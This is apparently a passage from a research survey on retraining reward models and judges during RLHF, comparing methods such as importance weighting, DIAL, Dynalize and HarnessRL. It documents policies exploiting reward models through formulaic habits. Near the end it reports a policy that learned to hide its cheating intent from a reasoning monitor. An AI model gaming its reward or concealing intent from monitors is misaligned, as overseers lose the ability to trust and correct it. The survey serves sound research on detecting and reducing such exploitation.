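Gains levelled off after three rounds for most methods, and every configuration still showed some overoptimization after four. Average scores understated how much remained. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions grew apart again at high KL, most rapidly in the first round. This measure doesn't compare scores answer by answer, so it could miss some errors, since two reward models can have identical score distributions and still disagree about which answers are good.

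Further rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on answers from the policy it was used to train gives back the same reward model. The term comes from performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they predict. A theorem in that field shows that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks the last condition. If two styles of answer earn almost the same reward, a slight change in the reward model can switch the policy from one to the other.

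The experiment used small models, few comparisons and a single gold model, so three may not be a general limit on useful rounds. The ordering of the choices is more informative, particularly the finding that better reward models did not repair a badly damaged policy.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

Like reward models, fine-tuned judges that write an explanation and a verdict go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, using maths problems with known answers. They sorted language models into a weaker group, which solved about 25% of the problems per attempt, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model. They trained three judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters, with three methods each, on solutions from either the weaker or the stronger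 group.

All nine judges trained on weaker models' solutions were less accurate on stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A better test of whether the training data was out of date is to evaluate judges on the same stronger models' solutions and change only their training data. Training on stronger models' solutions raised accuracy in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by about 4 on average.

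Switching entirely to new data did less harm to performance on old answers. Judges trained on stronger models' solutions ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better at judging weaker models' solutions than judges trained on those weaker solutions. Continual training, which trains a judge on older solutions and then on newer ones, gave a more balanced result than training on either kind alone. It also removes the need to restart from the base model in every round, which Wolf and colleagues did.

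Old answers matter in reinforcement learning if the policy restarts from π₀ or could return to an earlier exploit. If retraining makes the judge less accurate on those answers, it could fix one weakness and create another. Singh and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't trained on, so a new batch of labels should include new prompts as well as new answers to old prompts.

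None of the models in this study had trained against the judges, so the drops came from answers changing for other reasons. A policy that selects for a particular judge's errors would probably cause larger drops.

### Reweighting old labels

New labels are the expensive part of the loop, so several researchers have tried to retrain reward models without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The weight for a pair is

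w = [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] × [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the answers. The new reward model minimizes the average of

−w · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This technique is called *importance weighting*. If people still judge each pair the same way, the weighted average over old pairs equals, in expectation, the unweighted average over pairs from the current policy.

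In the earlier example, where short answers rose from 20% to 70% of answers, each derivation had a weight of 0.375 and each short answer 3.5. A pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights, so a pair of derivations has a weight of 0.14 and a pair of short answers 12.25. Weighting raises the share of short-answer pairs from 4% of the old data to 49%, matching their share of the current policy's pairs.

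#### The variance problem

Weights for whole texts are much more extreme than weights for two types of answer. Suppose the current policy makes each token 10% more likely than π₀ did. An answer of 106 tokens is then 1.1¹⁰⁶, or about 24,000, times as likely. The weight for a pair of such answers is the square of that ratio, about 600 million. A handful of pairs would then determine the reward model almost entirely.

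The paper proves an error bound that shows the cost. With n comparisons and a largest possible weight W, the reward model's excess loss on the current policy's answers is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

4W·C(n) + W·L·√((2/n) ln(2/δ)).

C(n) measures how well the reward model can fit random noise in n comparisons, and L is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The bound approaches zero as n grows, a guarantee that ordinary training on the old answers lacks. But both terms are proportional to W, the largest weight. If W is 10 instead of 1, it takes 100 times as many comparisons to make the second term equally small.

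The researchers therefore raised each weight to the power of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This turns a weight of 590 million into 1.02. The result is stable, but the weights are so close to equal that little of the correction remains.

#### What produced the gains

The method still gave clear improvements. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, for three stages. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label the data and to measure how often the policy's answers beat reference answers.

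| Policy and task | Ordinary training | With reweighted reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages over three seeds, and the others come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and evaluator, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward-model training added less than two hours to a run of about nine.

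Besides retraining the reward model, the method measures the KL penalty from the latest policy after each stage instead of from π₀, so the policy can move further. The researchers tested this change alone, with the original reward model and a single seed. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the moved reference won 67.5%, and the full method with two stages won 68.6%. Moving the reference therefore accounted for nearly 8 of the 9 points gained. DeepSeek-AI similarly replaced its reference policy every 400 steps.

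The strength of the weighting also had no consistent effect. In single runs, the win rate was 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03. The reweighted reward model may still help, since weakening the ordinary KL penalty alone didn't match the full method. But most of the measured gain can't be credited to a better-calibrated reward model.

### Matching new answers to old ones

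*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces a method called DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language). Unlike importance weighting, which doesn't use the current policy's answers at all, DIAL uses new answers without labels. It trains the reward model to rank the labelled answers correctly while making its internal representations of new answers look like those of old ones.

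The reward model has two output layers. One produces the reward and learns from the labelled pairs. The other, called the critic, learns to distinguish labelled answers from new ones. Training alternates between improving the critic and updating the underlying language model so that its representations of the two groups are harder to separate. If this succeeds, a rule learned on the labelled answers should also apply to the new ones.

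The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Wu and Choudhury justify the method with a bound:

error on new answers ≤ error on labelled answers + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar answers. The bound concerns the distance between the texts, while training shrinks the distance between the model's representations of them. Those representations can match even when people would judge the answers differently.

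Most of the paper's tests move a reward model between languages or datasets, but one tests policy drift. In that test, a 2-billion-parameter policy was trained on 227 questions that it should either answer or refuse. Some were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes over the questions, the policy wrote one new response per question, and DIAL adapted the reward model to those responses. The true reward was whether the policy had correctly complied or refused, as classified by Llama 3.1 8B.

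Across three seeds, the policy improved faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. Wu and Choudhury halved the learning rates every five passes in the DIAL runs, though they report that the same schedule didn't help the baseline. The task has only two acceptable kinds of behaviour, and the labelled data covered both. The experiment therefore shows that DIAL can help when familiar behaviour appears in new wording, which is a milder problem than a new exploit.

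Wu and Choudhury describe how the matching can go wrong. Suppose the labelled task is to find the one vegetable in a list of fruit, and the new task is to find the one fruit in a list of vegetables. The model could match the representations of the two groups perfectly and still learn the rule "choose whatever isn't fruit", which is always wrong on the new task.

### Answers unlike any labelled one

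Both methods can only use the judgements in the old labels. A language model gives every text some probability, so an importance weight exists for any answer, but a finite dataset doesn't contain every answer. Suppose π₀ writes a certain exploit once in a million answers. The experiments with importance weights used 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 answers, so there is a 57% chance that the data contains no example of the exploit. In that case, reweighting the data can't teach the reward model how people would judge the exploit.

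Even one example would be hard to use. If half of the current policy's answers now contain the exploit, the correct weight for that example is 0.5 divided by one millionth, or 500,000. At that weight, one rater's choice would decide how the reward model treats half of the policy's output. Raising the weight to the power of 0.001 reduces it to 1.013, so the example would count hardly more than any other.

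DIAL uses the new answers, but it can only infer their quality from their resemblance to old ones. Preference data always contains as many chosen answers as rejected ones. Suppose people would approve of only 20% of the policy's new answers. If the new representations matched the old ones perfectly, about half of the new answers would be grouped with the chosen ones. At least 30% of all new answers would then be in the wrong group, even though the critic would detect no difference between the old and new representations.

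Another approach derives the labels from the policy's own answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* tested one such method, RLP-SPG, as a baseline. RLP-SPG draws ten answers to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four answers, it labels an answer from that group as better than one from another group. The resulting summarization policies won 57.1% of comparisons on average, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, and varied widely between seeds. Agreement can be a reasonable sign of quality early in training. Once an exploit has spread, however, the largest group may consist of exploits, and the method would then train the reward model to prefer them.

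Developers can still use the weights and the critic to choose which answers people should label. A very high ratio π/π₀ means that the current policy is far more likely to produce an answer than the old one was. If the critic easily classifies an answer as new, that is a similar warning. Labelling comparisons that include these answers, alongside a random sample for the audit, adds labels where the old ones provide the least information.

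## Whether retraining removes exploitation or moves it

A reward model retrained on labelled exploits should score those exploits lower, but the policy may then find other answers that the new model overrates. Retraining is correcting the reward model if every round leaves it with fewer or less harmful weaknesses. If every round only replaces one set of exploits with another that does equal harm, the developer will need new labels for as long as training continues.

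### How to tell correction from chasing

To tell whether retraining removes exploitation or moves it, the developer runs several rounds under the same conditions. Each policy starts from the same weights and trains well past the point where gold reward peaks.

| Measured in each round | Correction | Chasing |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at which gold reward peaks | rises | stays about the same |
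| Fall in gold reward after the peak | shrinks | stays about the same |
| New exploits | rarer or milder | as common and as harmful |
| Exploits from earlier rounds | stay rare | may return |
| Labels needed for the next repair | fewer | about as many |

The gold score has to come from people or a model that took no part in labelling the training pairs. Otherwise an exploit that fools the labeller counts as an improvement. The developer also needs a comparison run in which the same number of new labels goes to ordinary answers. More data of any kind tends to make a reward model harder to exploit, so a later peak could reflect only the larger dataset. The developer keeps examples of exploits from every earlier round and checks that each new reward model scores them below good answers to the same prompts, in order to catch exploits that return.

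In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, β would fall over repeated rounds if retraining removed exploitation and stay constant if it only moved it. Their forecast of large gains from repeated rounds assumed a constant β, so retraining can be worthwhile even if it only moves exploitation, but the developer would then have to keep auditing indefinitely.

In Wolf and colleagues' four rounds, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed before the gains levelled off, which meets part of this test. Scores alone don't show whether the same exploits remained or new ones replaced them.

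### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, looked at the exploits themselves. Their method, Dynalize, published in October 2026, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ h_j(x, y),

where the sum runs over the penalties active at that step. Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h_j is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour that penalty j describes and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is 0.5.

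Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their reward-model scores and looks for bad habits in those that scored above their group's mean. If it finds examples of a habit from at least two prompts, it can add one penalty to the list, such as a penalty for asking several questions in one reply. A second pass discards any new penalty that overlaps with an existing one. A smaller model then checks every training answer against the whole list. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled answer triggers it.

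A penalty works only while the policy still writes some answers without the habit, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. If all 16 answers to a prompt open with "Okay", each reward and the mean fall by 0.5, so no advantage changes. If one of them opens differently, the penalty raises that answer's advantage by 0.47 and lowers each of the others by 0.03.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and a reward model trained on human preferences between stories scored them. They used benchmarks in place of a gold model. In MindEval, the policy counsels simulated patients and a model rates the conversations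 from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a model's ratings of the stories give a score from 0 to 100.

| Task and reward | Peak benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Mean reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

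Dynalize raised the peak score in both tasks and reduced the decline that followed, from 0.32 to 0.12 points in counselling and from 4.1 to 1.6 in writing.

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One patient mentioned having ice cream with their wife after her dentist's appointment. The policy trained without penalties replied as if this had been a first date, asked what she had been like, and then offered to talk about family or something else. Repetition also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of story-writing traces naming the Reddit forum that supplied the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

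Longer conversations didn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so that the reward model could see the earlier replies and might penalize the repetition. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and some of the same exploits appeared.

The penalty lists provide weak evidence that new exploits became rarer. In writing, GLM 5.2 added 11 different penalties in the first 100 steps and 4 in the next 100. In counselling it added 11 and then 9, but most of the later ones covered uncommon habits that disappeared within a few steps. The evidence is weak because the rule against overlap forces later penalties to be narrower. Overlong stories also came back, and GLM 5.2 had to reintroduce the penalty for them 20 steps after first adding it.

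### Retraining on the discovered exploits

For the counselling task, Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs from answers the policy generated during training. The preferred answer in each pair triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The rejected answer to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one.

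The MindEval score of a policy trained against the new reward model again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the new reward model, Dynalize produced 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other ways to exploit a reward model after developers correct specific biases.

The two lists overlap more than this suggests. Six of the 15 new penalties closely match old ones, covering lectures on clinical rationale, restatements of the patient's words, menus of options and stacked questions. These exploits survived or returned even though the new pairs targeted them. Another new penalty, for curt replies such as "Night.", looks like the result of overcorrection, since many of the original penalties were for wordiness. The new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour short replies,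 although the experiment didn't test this.

The way the researchers built the pairs may explain why the repair was weak. The preferred answers came from the top of the old reward model's scale, where overrated answers are concentrated. An exploit that GLM 5.2 had missed could therefore appear often among the preferred answers, and the new reward model would learn to keep rewarding it. Models applied the penalties that decided the labels, and no psychologist checked the pairs. The reported accuracies cover the general test set, so they don't measure whether the new reward model ranked the known exploits lower. It may never have learned the correction, or it may have learned it and the policy switched to other exploits.

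MindEval is also an imperfect measure of harm. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged MindEval, although two other judge models gave Dynalize a similar or larger lead. About half of the decline without penalties came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. Clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12 points.

This experiment retrained the reward model once, on one task, with no comparison run on ordinary labels. It shows that 15,000 model-labelled pairs didn't make the reward model safe to optimise for 200 steps. A second round of retraining, or pairs labelled by psychologists, might have worked better.

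### When repeated retraining converges

Performative prediction, the theory that supplied the idea of a stable reward model in the previous section, gives conditions under which retraining settles down. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change the data. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe retraining as

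θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss over data drawn from D(θₜ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. For a reward model, D(θ) is the set of labelled answers from a policy trained against it.

The theorem uses three constants. The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the parameters. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formula) limits how quickly its gradient can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If

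ε < γ/β,

this factor is below 1 and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. With a factor of 0.5, five rounds remove 97% of the initial distance. They also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is dropped.

Reward models don't reliably meet the curvature condition. For a pair whose chosen answer leads by z points, the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). This is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.045 when the lead is three points, and it approaches zero as the lead grows. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is exactly zero. A penalty on large scores would help with both problems, but a neural network's loss would still not be convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) is more suitable because it treats the data as depending on the model's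 predictions instead of its parameters.

The sensitivity condition is harder to satisfy. The policy that maximises average reward minus κ times the KL divergence from π₀ gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/κ). Suppose retraining changes the difference between two answers' rewards by 0.01. The odds between the two answers then change by a factor of 1.3 with κ = 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, and by a factor of about 22,000 with DeepSeek-AI's weight of 0.001. Real runs stop long before reaching this policy, so the actual change is smaller.

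The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. It may still converge in practice, so the failed assumptions don't prove that developers will always have new exploits to fix.

### Why a stable reward model can be a bad one

Even if retraining converges, the stable model may not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. Retraining converges to the point where θ = μ + εθ, or θ = μ/(1 − ε). The loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), because predicting a probability further from 1/2 makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable value of θ is 0.25 and the value that minimizes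 loss is 0.33.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and best models are close together if the data change only slightly when the model changes and the loss is well behaved. Without such limits, retraining can converge to the model with the highest possible loss on the data it produces, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows with constructed examples.

The theory is also harder to apply to reward models because it measures how well a model predicts labels, while the developer wants the policy to write good answers. Suppose a policy has collapsed and refuses every request. Raters can then compare only refusals, and a reward model retrained on those comparisons alone learns nothing about real answers. If its scores still favour refusals, the next policy will refuse too, so the reward model is stable even though the policy is useless.

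A low loss can even be a bad sign. A reward model can predict nearly every choice when half of a policy's answers are excellent and half are gibberish, but when all the answers are good, the choices are close to random. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' reward model was least accurate on the replies from their best policies.

### Regularisation, old data and cycling

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to policies that change their own rewards and surroundings. In single-turn text generation the surroundings are fixed, since each new word is simply added to the text, but the reward changes whenever the developer retrains the reward model. Mandal and colleagues add a penalty of weight λ that spreads the policy's behaviour more evenly over states and actions. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if

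λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

S is the number of states, γ here is the discount factor for future rewards, and ε_r and ε_p measure how sensitive the rewards and the environment are to the policy.

With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and fixed surroundings, the bound requires λ to exceed about 76,000, which would make any ordinary reward negligible. Meeting the bound is sufficient and may be far from necessary, but a language model has far more than 10 states, since every possible partial text is one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the result to large environments with a simpler linear structure. In this setting too, the stable policy can be worse than the best one, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes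 that earlier methods were all designed to reach a stable policy.

Without enough regularisation, retraining can cycle. In Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower, so a model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Answer length could cycle in the same way. A reward model that scores long answers higher leads to padding. Raters then prefer shorter answers, and the retrained reward model scores short answers higher until replies become too curt.

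Keeping old data breaks the cycle in this example. Each new model fitted to all the outcomes so far predicts their average. The predictions run 1, 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.43 and approach 1/2, which has the lowest loss even though no stable point exists. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems and can make it converge faster. This is a second reason, besides the larger dataset, why pooling did well in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

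Training can become less stable when several models learn at once. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that when several models predict the same outcome, small updates can lead to stability and large ones to chaos in the mathematical sense. This result is only suggestive for a judge and a policy, because they have different objectives.

A judge trained to compare two answers directly may depend less on which policy wrote its training answers than one trained to score each answer separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that an ideal preference model, which takes both answers as input, learns the same preferences from any mix of training answers, while the best scores for individual answers depend on the mix. With limited data, a preference model also depends on the mix.

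#### The theoretical case for convergence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can converge even when the model strongly influences its data. In the basic version, the expected label for an item x is

α · f\*(x) + b · fₜ(x),

where f\* is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the item's real quality, fₜ is the score of the model now in use, and b is the strength of its influence. With a penalty δ on squared scores, retraining gives

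fₜ₊₁ = (α · f\* + b · fₜ) / (1 + δ).

This converges to a multiple of f\* if |b| < 1 + δ. With α = 0.2, b = 1.5 and no penalty, the influence of the first model's scores grows by half each round. With δ = 1, that influence shrinks by a quarter each round, and the scores settle at 0.4 · f\*. The scale is wrong, but the items are still in the right order, and GRPO depends mostly on the order.

Hardt's result also holds when the model changes which items appear, as long as every item that could appear keeps some chance of appearing. If raters judge a given answer the same way whatever the reward model's score, b is zero and one unpenalised round of retraining recovers the quality signal, so exploits would disappear after that round.

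Exploits persist in practice because a real reward model has to generalise from labels on a tiny share of possible answers. The basic convergence theorem assumes access to the entire distribution of labelled answers and a model that can fit any function. Whether retraining corrects a real reward model therefore depends on how well the model generalises from each batch of labels to exploits that nobody has labelled, which the convergence theorems don't cover.

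### Revising the criteria during a run

Retraining between rounds lets an exploit spread for a whole run. HarnessRL (Wang, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) instead revises the scoring criteria while the policy trains. It starts with a rubric for each task, and a fixed judge marks each criterion as met or not met. When a language model finds that a criterion rewards something superficial, it proposes rewriting, reweighting or removing that criterion.

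A separate step, the critic, tests each proposed correction before it takes effect. The judge regrades the eight answers just written, and the critic accepts the change only if their mean score falls by 3.1 to 28 points out of 100. A smaller fall could be grading noise, and a larger one would be too drastic. HarnessRL also gives the policy hints about criteria it never meets and less often gives it tasks it has mastered.

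To measure the result, Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare pairs of answers without seeing the rubric. The table shows the shares of pairs for a 4-billion-parameter policy after 500 steps. AMARIS is an earlier method that only rewrites the rubric.

| Method | Rubric agrees with stronger judge | Rubric ranks the pair differently | Tied, low scores | Tied, high scores |
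|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 38.4% | 34.0% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| AMARIS | 44.0% | 29.7% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| HarnessRL | 48.9% | 27.2% | 10.5% | 13.4% |

Changing only one part of training reduced some failures but increased others. AMARIS reduced wrong rankings but produced more pairs in which both answers scored low, probably because the policy couldn't meet some of the stricter criteria. A method that only gave hints produced fewer of these pairs but more in which both answers scored high. HarnessRL reduced all three kinds of failure. Its average score on benchmarks outside the training tasks peaked at 49.8, compared with 43.9 for the fixed rubric, and was still 49.4 at step 500.

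Wang and colleagues also measured cycling directly, by counting how often an accepted rubric change undid a recent change to the same criterion. In the last 100 steps, such reversals made up 1.6% of accepted changes in HarnessRL, 18.2% in an extended version of AMARIS and 22.3% in HarnessRL without its critic and its record of earlier changes. The number of accepted changes also fell from 1,240 in the first 100 steps to 140 in the last 100, which is the pattern that correction should produce.

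However, the measure misses slow cycles. It looks back only to the previous two times the policy saw the task, which is about 34 steps on average with 8,600 tasks and 512 draws per step. In the paper's case study, a question about filter paper, the system introduced two criteria on coupling chemistry by step 30. They later dropped out, and the system restored them at step 260, then cut their weight 20 steps later.

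Rankings still differed from the stronger judge's on more than a quarter of pairs, and no people took part in the revisions. But two annotators checked the stronger judge on 240 groups of answers, and it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. Revising the rubric also makes the reward curve hard to interpret. On the filter-paper task, the mean reward fell from 100 to 33 between steps 130 and 260, while quality rose slightly according to the stronger judge.

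### Exploits that stay hidden

When a developer removes the exploits that a judge can recognise, the policy can still earn reward from those the judge misses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots and exploits that are harder to detect. The survey cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model monitored a policy's written reasoning for cheating on coding tasks. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the policy could learn to hide its intent and keep cheating. The survey concludes that the feedback loop between judge and policy needs human preference data from outside the loop.

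Dynalize can penalise only faults that GLM 5.2 recognises. The retraining experiment even treated answers in which GLM 5.2 found no fault as examples of good answers. If an exploit also fools human raters, its mean residual is near zero, and retraining reinforces its high score.

A falling number of detected exploits could therefore mean that the reward model is better or that the remaining exploits are better hidden. To find out which, a developer can take answers with no detected exploit from each round and have experts check them at length, or compare them with an answer key on tasks that have one. If these answers get worse from round to round, retraining has replaced detected exploits with undetected ones.

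### The case for correction

The strongest results for correction come from searching for a reward model's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) finds answers that fool the reward model and adds them to its training data. Policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. The same kind of attack also succeeded less and less often over repeated rounds of this training. A later peak and fewer successful attacks are both signs of correction, but a reward model can become robust to one search method and remain vulnerable to others.

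*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point than policies trained against the ordinary reward model, and still produced answers that a model judge preferred. The smaller movement suggests that less of the training went into learning exploits.

Correction is also practical because reinforcement learning makes the most rewarding exploits common, and therefore easy to find. If 60% of replies share a fault, an audit of 290 replies will contain about 174 examples of it. Each round of labeling then focuses on the weaknesses that the policy exploits most, and the remaining ones should be harder to reach or less rewarding.

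### The case for chasing

That argument assumes the harm is concentrated in a few weaknesses. Suppose each round of retraining removes one batch of exploits and the policy then uses the next. If each batch does half as much harm as the one before, three rounds cut the harm to an eighth. If there are hundreds of equally harmful batches, three rounds make no noticeable difference. Baldo and colleagues' retraining experiment looks more like the second case, because the benchmark score fell again after a repair that added half as many pairs as the original dataset contained.

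A more robust reward model may also do little to improve the best policy. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, hardening the reward model mostly prevented the later decline in policy quality and raised the peak only slightly. The researchers suspect that too many adversarial examples cause overfitting because they are not very diverse. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds that training a policy against a succession of reward models makes convergence harder.

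If Aouad and colleagues' logarithmic law also holds for data from repeated rounds, even steady progress will need more and more labels.

New exploits can also appear when the policy becomes more capable, as Kenton and colleagues' judge-impersonating policy suggests. A reward model corrected over several rounds for one policy may therefore need the whole process again for the next policy.
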